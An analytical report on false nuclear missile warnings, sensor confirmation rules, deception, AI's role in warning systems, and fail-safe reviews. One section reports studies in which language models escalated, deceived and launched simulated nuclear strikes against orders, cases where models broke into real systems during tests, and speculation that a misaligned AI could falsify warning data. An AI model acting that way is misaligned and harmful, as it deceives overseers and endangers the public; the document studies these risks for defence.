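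Spreading false reports outside the warning system requires no technical access. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to an invented news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. More recently, American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and helped spread them, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Fake news cannot make a radar report a missile, but it can change how officers interpret the radar's report. It would matter even more under the rule Bruce Blair described, in which intelligence could count as one of the two sources needed for high confidence.

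No one is publicly known to have falsified strategic nuclear warning data, and all the false alarms described so far had accidental causes. This is only modestly reassuring, because both an intruder and an embarrassed victim would have reasons to keep quiet, and a state able to falsify the data would probably save that ability for a war.

### AI as a fallible part of the system

In a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke distinguish AI that states use in nuclear weapons systems, around them and against them. For false warning, it also matters whose purpose the AI serves. The AI might be a component that errs by accident, a tool for a human attacker, or a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

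In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, was already seeking software to combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the software should produce "confidence-scored alerts" for human analysts or automated systems. It should deliver results within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two, and is also meant to improve attribution.

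This is a missile-defence project, and Peck does not connect it with the warning that goes to the president. The two could still become more closely linked. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that integrating NC3 is one of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's plan to connect its command networks. AI is central to the plan's work on making sense of incoming data. Senior officers also want AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

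*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes nuclear operations as currently "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although the Pentagon has continued to bring AI into the cybersecurity of NC3. None of this is evidence that a machine-learning system now makes the strategic warning judgement.

AI could reasonably be expected to help prevent accidental false warnings. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) lists three possible uses. Software could filter out false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude, and Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force in 2024. It could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles, and detect unusual readings that indicate a faulty sensor. Many of the experts interviewed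 for NTI in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) also expected AI to make warnings faster and more accurate.

An AI that assessed warning data would have to meet a high standard. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD held 18,795 conferences on routine events and possible threats, and officers referred six cases to the next level, or about one in 3,100. (The total is the sum of the yearly counts that Marsh obtained.) An AI that mistook one event in a thousand for an attack would have raised about 19 alarms over the same period. To match the officers, it would have needed to judge about 99.97 per cent of events correctly, and all its alarms would still have been false because no attack came.

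Good software might well beat that. How often it would miss a real attack is much harder to measure, because no large nuclear attack has ever happened and so there are no recordings to train or test it on. Shaw and colleagues conclude that developers would need synthetic data, or artificial examples of attacks, and one of their interviewees urged great care in making and checking them. A model trained this way learns to recognise the attacks its designers imagined. It might overlook a real attack that looked different, or accept a false one that looked as they expected.

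Shaw and colleagues suggest having several distinct models vote on each warning, so that one model's error does not decide the result. This should help if the models make different mistakes. But if they were all trained on the same synthetic attacks or all received the same false data, their agreement would mean little, because they could all be wrong for the same reason, which would be another common-cause failure.

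Agahi adds that a system may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. Agahi cites the 2026 war against Iran as a warning against relying on assessments that nobody has adequately checked. In that war, American forces used AI to identify possible targets, and a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people. There is even less time to check a missile warning than to check a choice of target.

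### AI as an attacker's tool

Evidence that AI helps hackers grew much stronger in 2026. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says that in November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The centre judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

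Most of this evidence concerns ordinary software and networks reachable over the internet. Someone who wanted to falsify a missile warning would have to get into an isolated military network, understand specialised and mostly secret software, and produce false data that experienced officers would accept. AI may greatly speed up the programming but help little with gaining physical access or secret knowledge. The public findings therefore show neither that AI can break into an isolated warning system nor that such a system is safe. Outsiders also cannot tell how isolated the systems are, or how much AI is helping the people who defend them.

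The people around a warning system are easier to reach than the system itself. One expert in the NTI interviews said, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it." Shaw and colleagues describe how an attacker could use commercial data and AI to identify large numbers of nuclear personnel and send each one messages designed to deceive, distract or blackmail them. Interviewees also feared that faked audio or video of trusted people could reach a leader through unsecured channels. AI has probably changed this route of attack more than any other in the table, because it makes convincing fakes cheap to produce and the attacker needs no access to a guarded network.

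Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Shaw and colleagues discuss, predicts that the balance will shift further, making it easier to put false data into an adversary's systems than to detect it. AI also gives defenders new ways to spot inconsistencies, but the deceiver needs to succeed only once, in a crisis, and can prepare for years.

Research on past cyber operations is more reassuring. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* reviews studies of real incidents, war games and survey experiments, and reports that crises involving cyber operations have not been more violent and that the operations have sometimes calmed them, possibly because people respond less emotionally to a hack than to an open use of force. That explanation does not apply well to false warning, because a leader who believes a forged report does not know about the hack and would be responding to what looked like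 incoming nuclear missiles.

Few governments would have a reason to forge a warning of attack. A state that faked an attack from its own territory would invite a nuclear strike from its rival. Human attackers would gain more by hiding a real attack, weakening trust in the warning system, or making two other countries fight each other.

### AI acting for its own ends

The threat of retaliation might not deter a misaligned AI as it does a government, so the AI could have fewer reasons not to falsify warning data. The likelihood that such a system would try this is very uncertain, and experiments so far provide only indirect evidence.

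Several studies have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In one that Fujimoto and Benz describe, Rivera and colleagues (2024) gave five models the role of military or foreign-policy decision-makers. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options, although peaceful actions were more common. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models and found that some behaved catastrophically and deceived others without being told to. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. In a more recent study at King's College London, which AI Frontiers discusses, models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises.

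These results come from models that already had authority over weapons in a game. Forging a warning would be a different task, and the models may have behaved as they did partly because they had been given a role in a fictional crisis.

Real incidents also provide some evidence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. These cases differ greatly from an AI secretly planning to deceive a military, because the models were carrying out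 hacking tasks that people had given them, on networks they could reach. But the cases show that an AI can break into a real system when nobody intended it to.

A misaligned AI outside the warning network would face the same barriers as a human intruder, but one already working inside a processing centre would not, because its job would give it access to several data streams at once. An AI that officials installed to reduce false alarms could therefore become the most dangerous source of them.

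It is difficult to check in advance whether an AI model would falsify warning data. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with arms control, where inspectors once measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can show that an AI model will behave safely. Researchers can partly interpret what happens inside a model, but their methods do not yet provide proof that experts would generally accept. There is no public evidence that any AI has tried to falsify military warning data for its own ends.

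### Why sceptics doubt that AI will start a nuclear war

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine. Political leaders are confident in their own judgement, and an elected leader who proposed trusting AI with nuclear war would face a public outcry. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up control, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. The technology is also a poor fit, because AI is useful for finding thousands of moving targets in a conventional war, but nuclear planners mostly choose large, fixed targets in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for making nuclear decisions.

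This is a strong argument against the fear that a machine will be allowed to decide on a launch, but it has much less to do with warning. The Chinese military can oppose letting AI make nuclear decisions while its researchers build AI to recognise incoming missiles, and Richter and Tom found that some were doing so. AI Frontiers also predicts that AI will make nuclear war more likely in other ways, including by misleading the people who decide. It says AI has proved very hard to protect against opponents who manipulate its input data, which is one reason leaders will not trust it with a launch. This weakness would also matter in a warning system, even if the AI could not launch anything.

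### What pledges of human control leave open

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons, and Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. After meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi reached an agreement that was broader in scope. According to an interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

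These promises are useful because they rule out the simplest way for an AI error to cause a launch, but they are rather weak. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have readily disavowed algorithms that launch by themselves but have made no formal commitments to renounce them. Neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how the Shenzhen agreement will work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

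Even if a promise to keep humans in control were kept perfectly, a person could still decide on the basis of false data. Every decision-maker in the false alarm of June 1980 was human, and humans would still have been in control if they had believed their screens and the president had ordered a launch. Shaw and colleagues call human control a "necessary but insufficient" approach for this reason, and several of their interviewees feared "good decisions based on bad information".

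AI could make the problem worse even if it only advises. One interviewee worried that briefings written by language models can be so detailed and polished that a president assumes experienced people have already weighed the evidence. The president may never have rehearsed the decision and would have only minutes to make it. Under those conditions, human control may consist only of approving what the briefing recommends.

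A useful pledge would therefore also need to cover what happens to the data before the leader sees them. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. One safeguard might require that the leader always see the separate result from each kind of sensor alongside any combined score. Another might require a person to check an AI's warning against raw data that the AI has not processed. Both are harder to verify from outside than a promise about who gives the order, because every nuclear state keeps the software and procedures involved secret.

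In September 2026, China and the US also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Neither step depends on inspecting the other side's software. A leader who doubted a warning could check it with the other side over a crisis line, if someone knowledgeable answered within a few minutes and the leader was prepared to believe the answer.

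## Does confirmation by two kinds of sensor still work when both are falsified?

Separate accidents rarely make a satellite and a radar report the same missiles, but a deceiver can produce matching errors on purpose. If deception is possible, agreement between the two sensors is strong evidence of an attack only to the extent that both are hard to falsify. A state can work out part of that difficulty from its own rules.

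### What a voting rule can withstand

Suppose a state has n data streams and treats an attack as real when at least k of them report it, and suppose every stream that has not been falsified is correct. A deceiver must then falsify at least k streams to fake an attack, and at least n − k + 1 to hide a real one, since fewer than k streams can be left reporting it.

| Rule | Streams needed to fake an attack | Streams needed to hide an attack | Corrupted streams the rule withstands, whichever the deceiver tries |
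|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Strict dual phenomenology is a 2-of-2 rule, which confirms an attack only when both sensor streams show one. A deceiver must falsify both streams to fake an attack, but can hide a real one by silencing either. If a third stream is added and any two are enough for confirmation, silencing one no longer hides an attack, although a deceiver who wants to fake one can now falsify whichever two are easiest.

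In every row, the number of corrupted streams needed to fake an attack and the number needed to hide one add up to n + 1, so for a fixed n, a state can make faking harder only by making hiding easier. To withstand f corrupted streams in both cases, k and n − k + 1 must each be at least f + 1. Adding the two conditions gives n + 1 ≥ 2f + 2, or n ≥ 2f + 1, so most streams must be uncorrupted.

The 2-of-3 rule also produces more accidental alarms than 2-of-2, because any of three pairs of streams can err together. In the earlier example, two poor sensors overlapped by chance about 0.19 times a year. With three such sensors, two would overlap about 0.57 times a year. The 3-of-4 rule would nearly eliminate accidental alarms and is the hardest of the three rules to fool, but it needs four independent streams, which few states have.

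### A stricter bound for command posts

Counting how many sensors report an attack works only if everyone sees the same reports. In June 1980, a faulty circuit put false reports of missiles on the screens at Strategic Air Command and only later on one at the Pentagon.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), partly funded by the US ballistic missile defence programme, studied this kind of fault. Generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them are traitors who send different messages to different colleagues. The loyal generals can be sure of agreeing despite m traitors only if there are at least 3m + 1 generals. Tolerating one traitor therefore requires at least four generals, although three would be enough for a loyal majority.

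The reason is easier to see with a warning centre and two command posts. The first post receives "attack" from the centre, but the second post says it received "no attack". Either the second post is lying or the centre sent two different messages, and the first post cannot tell which. It has to follow the centre in case the second post is lying. The second post must follow the centre for the same reason, so a lying centre can make one post prepare for war while the other stands down.

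A third post solves the problem. Each post tells the others what it received from the centre, then takes the majority of the three messages. If one post lies, the two honest ones outvote it. If the centre lies, all three posts compare the same three messages and reach the same verdict.

This result assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver notices if a message fails to arrive. If the generals can also sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, 3m + 1 generals are no longer needed. Two posts that exchange signed messages can see that the centre has sent them conflicting messages.

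The generals also need a default for when a message is missing, and Lamport and colleagues chose "retreat". A nuclear command that refuses to launch on missing or contradictory data follows the same principle. If Bruce Blair was right, NORAD once did something closer to the opposite and counted an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack.

But command posts can all agree on a false report. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge this, using the radars of a missile defence system as one of their examples. Their method ensures only that all the computers use the same input, and a broken radar may supply a meaningless one. A warning system therefore has to meet both the 3m + 1 bound for the computers and command posts that relay reports and the 2f + 1 bound for the sensors that supply the evidence.

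### When two explanations fit the same data

Besides detecting an object, sensors track its position and speed over several minutes, and a computer might be able to use this detail to identify which sensors are giving false data. Control engineers have studied this problem in machinery and power grids, where they want to estimate the state of a physical system even though an attacker controls some of the sensors.

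Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that the extra detail does not remove the majority limit. In the linear systems they studied, a computer can always recover the true state only if fewer than half of the sensors are under attack. Almost all such systems reach that limit, so they can tolerate one attacked sensor out of three or four and two out of five or six, but none out of two.

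No calculation can recover the true state when two different states could each explain all the readings. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives an example with five sensors, two of them attacked. Two sensors' readings fit state A, two fit state B, and the fifth fits both. Either A is true and the attacker controls the second pair, or B is true and the attacker controls the first pair.

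The fifth sensor is useless here because it would give the same reading in either state. Fawzi and colleagues show that a computer can tell any two states apart despite q attacked sensors only if more than 2q sensors give different readings for them. For missile warning, this means that a sensor counts only if it could distinguish the reported attack from no attack at that moment, so a country with two kinds of sensor may have only one that counts. A radar provides no information until the missile has risen above the radar's horizon. In 2006, Russian satellites provided none about a launch from the Pacific. Richter and Tom consider dual phenomenology hard to apply to cruise missiles and bombers, which give off much less heat than ballistic missiles.

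Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that engineers can sometimes do better than the majority limit. One of Liu's methods calculates the state under each possible choice of attacked sensors, then looks for an answer that appears more than once. This works if the false readings conflict with one another, but if the attacker has made them consistent, the false answer also appears repeatedly. Liu thinks an attacker would find the method very hard to defeat, but anyone faking a missile attack would already be trying to make the sensor streams match.

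*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) reports a more hopeful result for mobile phone networks. It considers a monitor that must decide whether a network is in a safe condition when an attacker has falsified some of its measurements. The monitor only has to determine which side of a boundary the network's state is on, not the full state. In the example network, this let it tolerate two or three corrupted channels, depending on where the boundary lay, instead of one. Similarly, a president needs to know whether a large attack is under way, not the path of every warhead.

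Al-Eryani also found that the majority limit no longer applies if the monitor knows in advance that the attacker cannot reach certain channels, and those channels are enough to answer the question on their own. The monitor can then get the right answer even if every other channel is false. In the example, making three measurements trustworthy raised the number of corrupted ones the monitor could tolerate from two to six. A nuclear state would similarly gain more from a few streams it had good reason to trust than from many doubtful ones, but it would need to know which streams to trust before the crisis began.

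None of these results comes from a missile-warning system, and they apply to such systems only in part. They assume a limit on the number of corrupted streams, and no one can supply that number for a real network. They also treat each stream as a separate target, so three streams that pass through one processing centre count as one. If a deceiver launches real rockets, every sensor reports correctly and the results do not apply.

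The models also leave out human judgement, such as the reasoning that made Stanislav Petrov doubt a warning of only five missiles. The bounds limit what the data alone can establish. If half or more of the relevant streams could be false, officers have to look for evidence elsewhere.

### Working out the odds

A president does not know how many streams are corrupt and has to think in probabilities. Suppose both kinds of sensor report an attack. The invented numbers below give the chance, before the report, that each of its possible causes would occur that day.

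| Possible cause of the joint report | Chance on a given day |
|---|---|
| Real attack | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accidental alarm in both streams | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Deception that reaches both streams | 1 in 100,000 |

If each of these would certainly make both streams report an attack, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, reduces to comparing the chances in the table. If the president considers only attack and accident, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the attack is real. If the president also considers deception, a chance of one in a million is compared with one slightly greater than one in 100,000, and the odds fall to about 1 to 10. The probability of a real attack drops from 99.9 per cent to about 9 per cent, although the sensors and their reports are the same.

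The deception figure may be far too high. It makes deception ten times as likely as an attack, although there is no publicly known case and few governments have a motive. If the true figure were a thousand times lower, or 1 in 100 million, the odds would be about 91 to 1 in favour of a real attack. That would still leave a chance of about one per cent that the president would be starting a nuclear war in response to a false warning. A leader can safely ignore deception only if it is much rarer than the one-in-a-billion accident, and no one has the evidence to show that it is.

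A crisis makes a real attack more likely, but it is also when a deceiver would act, so it does not necessarily improve the odds that a warning is real. If attack and deception both become a hundred times more likely, those odds stay at about 1 to 10.

If a third sensor also reports the attack, its report adds less confirmation the more likely it is that a deceiver who controls the first two sensors' data also controls the third's.

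| Chance that the deceiver also controls the third stream | Odds of a real attack after the third stream confirms it |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 to 10 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 to 1 |

An expensive new satellite may belong in the top row if it sends its data through the same processing centre as the others, while an old radar with its own line to the command post could belong much further down.

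Silence from the third sensor can be more informative than confirmation. Suppose the sensor would miss a real attack one time in 20, and the deceiver has a 1 in 10 chance of controlling it. If it reports nothing, the odds of a real attack fall from 1:10 to about 1:180. This helps only if the leader sees that one sensor disagreed.

### Keeping the streams apart

The simplest remedy is to show each sensor's result separately. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on feeding sensors false signals, describes experiments in which researchers took control of a combined result by falsifying the input to a single sensor. In one case, a false satellite navigation signal was enough because the other instruments' readings had become so uncertain that the software relied mainly on satellite navigation. A warning computer that gives more weight to whichever reading appears most certain could have the same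 weakness, because a forged signal can produce a reading that appears very certain. Showing the results separately would expose the disagreement, but it would not help if someone controlled both sensors or the screen that displayed their results.

Separate software and staff would make it harder for one intrusion to reach both streams. The satellite and radar teams would each have their own programs, suppliers and lines to the command posts, and would record their verdicts before seeing each other's. This is expensive, and two teams can still make the same mistake if they work from the same specification. A program that checks the warning also needs to receive its own data. Al-Eryani shows that a monitor which reads only the messages of the systems it is checking cannot tolerate any corruption, because it has no information from outside the attacker's reach. An AI that reviewed only a processing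 centre's reports would have the same weakness.

If each satellite or radar signs its measurements digitally, a command post can tell whether anyone altered them in transit. This authentication is probably the best defence against an intruder in the network, and it provides the unforgeable messages that relax Lamport and colleagues' bound. But it cannot correct a deceived sensor, which would sign its false measurements like any others. As Al-Eryani puts it, "Authentication of a channel does not confer truthfulness of its content." An intruder can also defeat authentication by breaking into the equipment and altering measurements before they are signed, or by stealing the key.

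Engineers can actively test the sensors on a machine they control. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) describes a method that adds small deliberate movements to the machine's controls and checks whether each suspect sensor responds as it should. In simulations of a drone, this exposed false data from its satellite navigation and laser scanner. The method needs some sensors that are known to be secure, and it can't be applied directly to missile warning because a defender cannot steer an enemy's missiles. The nearest equivalent would be to check that every sensor reports launches whose time and place its operators already know. A deceiver could pass that test by leaving the data alone until the day of the deception.

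Allied sensors could add a data stream that is harder for the same deceiver to reach. The benefit comes from separate equipment and people, so a radar on allied soil that reports only to the American processing centre adds little. An ally with its own sensors, analysts and line to the president would add much more. But a deceiver could also infiltrate the ally's government, and that government's own fears might affect its judgement.

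### Asking the supposed attacker

A leader who doubts a warning can telephone the government that appears to have launched. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war.

A simple denial is weak evidence, since a government that had launched would deny it too. If a denial is equally likely either way, the odds in the example stay at 1 to 10. The other side's answer helps if an attacker could not easily have given it. For example, if it says the object is a research rocket and gives the place where it will come down, radars can check this within minutes. Hotlines are probably most useful when a third party has falsified the data, because both leaders then want to discover the deception.

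The call is itself risky because it tells an innocent government that its rival may be minutes from launching, which could tempt that government to launch first. Both sides also need a way to confirm who is speaking, now that AI can imitate a leader's voice, and a speaker whose identity is confirmed could still lie.

### The Joint Data Exchange Center

The Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 led to the most ambitious plan for rivals to compare warnings. In September 1998, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that the United States and Russia would share early-warning data.

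A temporary version did operate in Colorado Springs, where American and Russian officers spent the turn of the millennium together because officials feared that computers would misread the year 2000. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia form Y2K nuke center* (1999) quotes Pentagon official John Hamre saying in advance that the Russians would not be able to manipulate the American data there. Russia could install its own secure lines to commanders in Moscow. FAS's *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC)* calls the temporary centre a success, though it ran only briefly and in a calm period.

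Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the agreement for a permanent centre in Moscow on 4 June 2000. According to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000), the centre would cost $7 million, occupy a renovated schoolhouse and be finished by June 2001.

The White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000) contains the full text of the plan. Officers from both countries would run the centre together and exchange reports in near real time, if possible. Each report would give the time and area of the launch, the general class of missile, its direction and, where known, the time and area of impact. The officers would also help to resolve "ambiguous situations". The exchange would first cover the two countries' own long-range missiles and most of their space launches. The launch of a research rocket from Norway inspired the plan, but the exchange would not have covered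 such a launch until a later phase.

The agreement left taxes and liability unsettled, and these two matters then stopped it. One article postponed a decision on taxes and customs duties, and another barred construction until the two sides had agreed who would be liable for damage. In a report from about 2001, reposted by Fox News (2015), the Pentagon's Philip Jamison explained that Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the building work. Jamison still hoped that the centre could open for testing at the end of 2002.

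By then a larger dispute was developing over the Bush administration's missile defence plans. Russia's objections to them caused the next delay, according to Collina (2010) in *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification*. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev tried to revive the joint data exchange centre in July 2009 and again on 24 June 2010, twenty days after the agreement's original ten-year term ran out. The two countries never built it. The Clinton Library's *joint data exchange center* describes it as staffed around the clock, but that was only the plan. The prospects are no better now. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in 2026, as the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) notes.

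The centre probably would not have exposed a deception by one of the two governments, because the agreement called for processed reports that did not identify the sensors behind them. A Russian officer could not have seen whether an American report came from a satellite, a radar or both, and could not have checked the raw data. An officer who feared an American attack would have had little reason to trust a screen showing no American launches, since the United States supplied that information. The exchange would have been much more useful if another country had launched a missile, or if someone other than the two governments had forged the warning.

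### Would more channels make things worse?

Podvig thinks that measures like these are as likely to cause an accident as to prevent one. Warning systems are already complex, and each new sensor or link can interact with the rest in unforeseen ways. One proposal was to put acoustic or video sensors beside missile silos so that the other side could see that nothing had been launched. Podvig objects that in a crisis, officers might suspect that someone had tampered with a silent sensor. A data exchange could cause similar trouble when one side detects an attack that the other does not report. The exchange is meant to handle that situation, but no one can be sure that it would work under pressure.

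One reply is that Russian and American sensors could contradict each other even without a link between them. If Russian sensors show missiles and American sensors do not, the link gives officers a reason to pause that they would otherwise lack. The 2000 agreement also required the two sides to write procedures for ambiguous cases, and officers who had compared hundreds of ordinary launches would have had practice. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance*, by a study group with American, Canadian and Russian experts, described the proposed centre as potentially pathbreaking.

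Supporters of better warning also argue that a leader who can see that no missiles are coming has less reason to strike first, and that good data could help identify the real attacker. Podvig considers these benefits marginal, because a command system that does not rely on warning can do without it. Podvig also argues that leaders who believe they have the tools to manage a crisis may be readier to enter one, but gives no examples of this, so the claim is speculative. The concern about contradictory data is better founded, because a deceiver could create contradictions to make officers distrust an accurate channel.

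A state could reduce the danger by deciding beforehand how it will use reports from each new channel. It might let a foreign report count against an alarm but never in favour of one, and treat silence or a broken link as no evidence. Forged reports could then never help to start a war, but a rival that really was attacking could use them to delay the response. A government that intends to launch before the missiles land will probably refuse to take that risk, while one that is prepared to wait has much less to lose from a delay.

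### What a fail-safe review could test

All these remedies depend on how independent the streams are, which a state can investigate without negotiating with anyone. A nuclear fail-safe review comprehensively examines a state's nuclear weapons and the systems around them to find weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

The United States held a fail-safe review in the early 1990s, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to lead an independent committee on nuclear command and control. The government later made improvements that the committee had identified, according to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*. Congress ordered a new review in the defence act for 2022. Its mandate covered the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and of attack warning and assessment systems.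 One aim was to reduce the risk of mistaken use after a false warning. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, but gives no findings. The published mandate does not show whether the reviewers tested the satellite and radar streams for independence.

Reviewers could begin such a test by mapping everything each stream depends on between the sensor and the leader, including computers, software, suppliers, power and people. They would then look for the smallest set of these that a deceiver would have to corrupt to satisfy the rule for a confirmed attack.

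If satellites and radars both report to one processing centre, and only the centre informs the command post, the smallest set of components a deceiver must falsify has one member, the centre, even though the rule nominally requires two kinds of sensor. If the command post also has a direct line from each kind of sensor, and these lines must agree with the centre, a false report from the centre is no longer enough. The smallest set then rises to two, because deceiving both kinds of sensor would still work. In 1980 Strategic Air Command had direct lines from only some of the radars, so its protection depended on which radars were supposed to have detected the missiles.

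Reviewers could also test officers by feeding matching false reports into both streams on an isolated copy of the system. They could see whether the officers looked for raw data, how long they took and whether they noticed a disagreement. Reviewers could also search old records for false alarms that coincided more often than chance would predict. This would reveal accidental links between the streams, but little about a deceiver who had not yet acted.

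AI makes it harder to check that the two sensor streams are independent. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume, as earlier reviews could, that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. If the same AI model helps interpret both satellite and radar data, reviewers should count it as a shared component of the two streams, even if it runs on separate computers.

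A review can find a shared weakness but cannot prove that none remains, and a later software update may create a new one. The review's detailed results have to stay secret because an attacker could use them as a guide. The methods are less sensitive, and countries could learn how to look for shared weaknesses without revealing their own. NTI and its partners have held workshops on fail-safe reviews with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan.

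## Does more time to decide help against a deceiver?

Extra time helps against a deceiver only if officers can use it to get evidence that the deceiver does not control. It helps a great deal against accidental alarms, because officers can recognize most of them as false once they start checking.

### How quickly accidental alarms fall apart

Barrett and colleagues built their 2013 model of mistaken nuclear war as a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a disaster. The disaster here is an American or Russian launch in response to a false warning. For that to happen, a false alarm has to reach the middle level of review, officers have to promote it to the level that involves the national leader, and the leader has to order a launch. In a crisis, an alarm from a single kind of sensor, which officers would normally check and dismiss, can also count as serious if nobody has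 explained it before the decision time runs out.

The model treats alarms as random events that arrive independently at a constant average rate. Decision time matters mainly in the crisis shortcut, where the chance that an alarm remains unresolved is

P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y).

Here w is the decision time, y is the average time officers need to resolve an alarm, and e is about 2.718. The formula implies that officers resolve the same share of the remaining alarms every minute. If y is 5 minutes, that share is about 18 per cent. If a leader has 5 minutes to decide, 37 per cent of alarms would still be unresolved at the deadline. Having 15 minutes would reduce that to 5 per cent.

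At the average rate in Marsh's counts, a three-week crisis would produce about eight such alarms. About three of them would still be unresolved when time ran out if leaders had 5 minutes to decide, compared with an expected 0.4 if they had 15.

Five minutes is a round figure for illustration. In their supplement, Barrett and colleagues let y vary from 1 to 6 minutes, with 3.5 as the most likely value. They also give decision times for each kind of attack, adapted from 1980s work by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott. The last column below applies the formula to their most likely values for a crisis.

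| Country receiving the warning | Supposed attack | Most likely decision time | Alarms still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land-based missiles | about 20 min | 0.3% |
| United States | Submarine missiles | about 3 min | 40% |
| Russia | Land-based missiles | 16 min | 1% |
| Russia | Submarine missiles | effectively 0 | 100% |

Nearly all of the danger in this part of the model therefore comes from submarines close to the other country's coast.

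### What the model estimated

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different combinations of plausible inputs. The table gives the June 2013 preprint's median annual probability of a mistaken launch. In the base case, leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, while in the other column they would believe one only during a crisis.

| Posture | Base case | Crises only |
|---|---|---|
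| As it stood | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One country keeps its missile submarines far from the other's coast | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both do | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both do | 0.005 | 0.001 |

An annual probability of 0.009 is about one in 110. The 90 per cent range for the base case is 0.0002 to 0.07, or one in 5,000 to about one in 14. The figures for lowered alert assume that neither country can reliably tell when the other has lowered its alert level.

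Keeping submarines away removes nine-tenths of the risk in a crisis but only two-thirds in the base case. The reduction is larger in a crisis because the extra minutes give time to resolve single-sensor alarms, which lead to a launch only in a crisis. A country that moves its own submarines away gives the extra time to its rival, but it also benefits because the rival is less likely to attack it by mistake.

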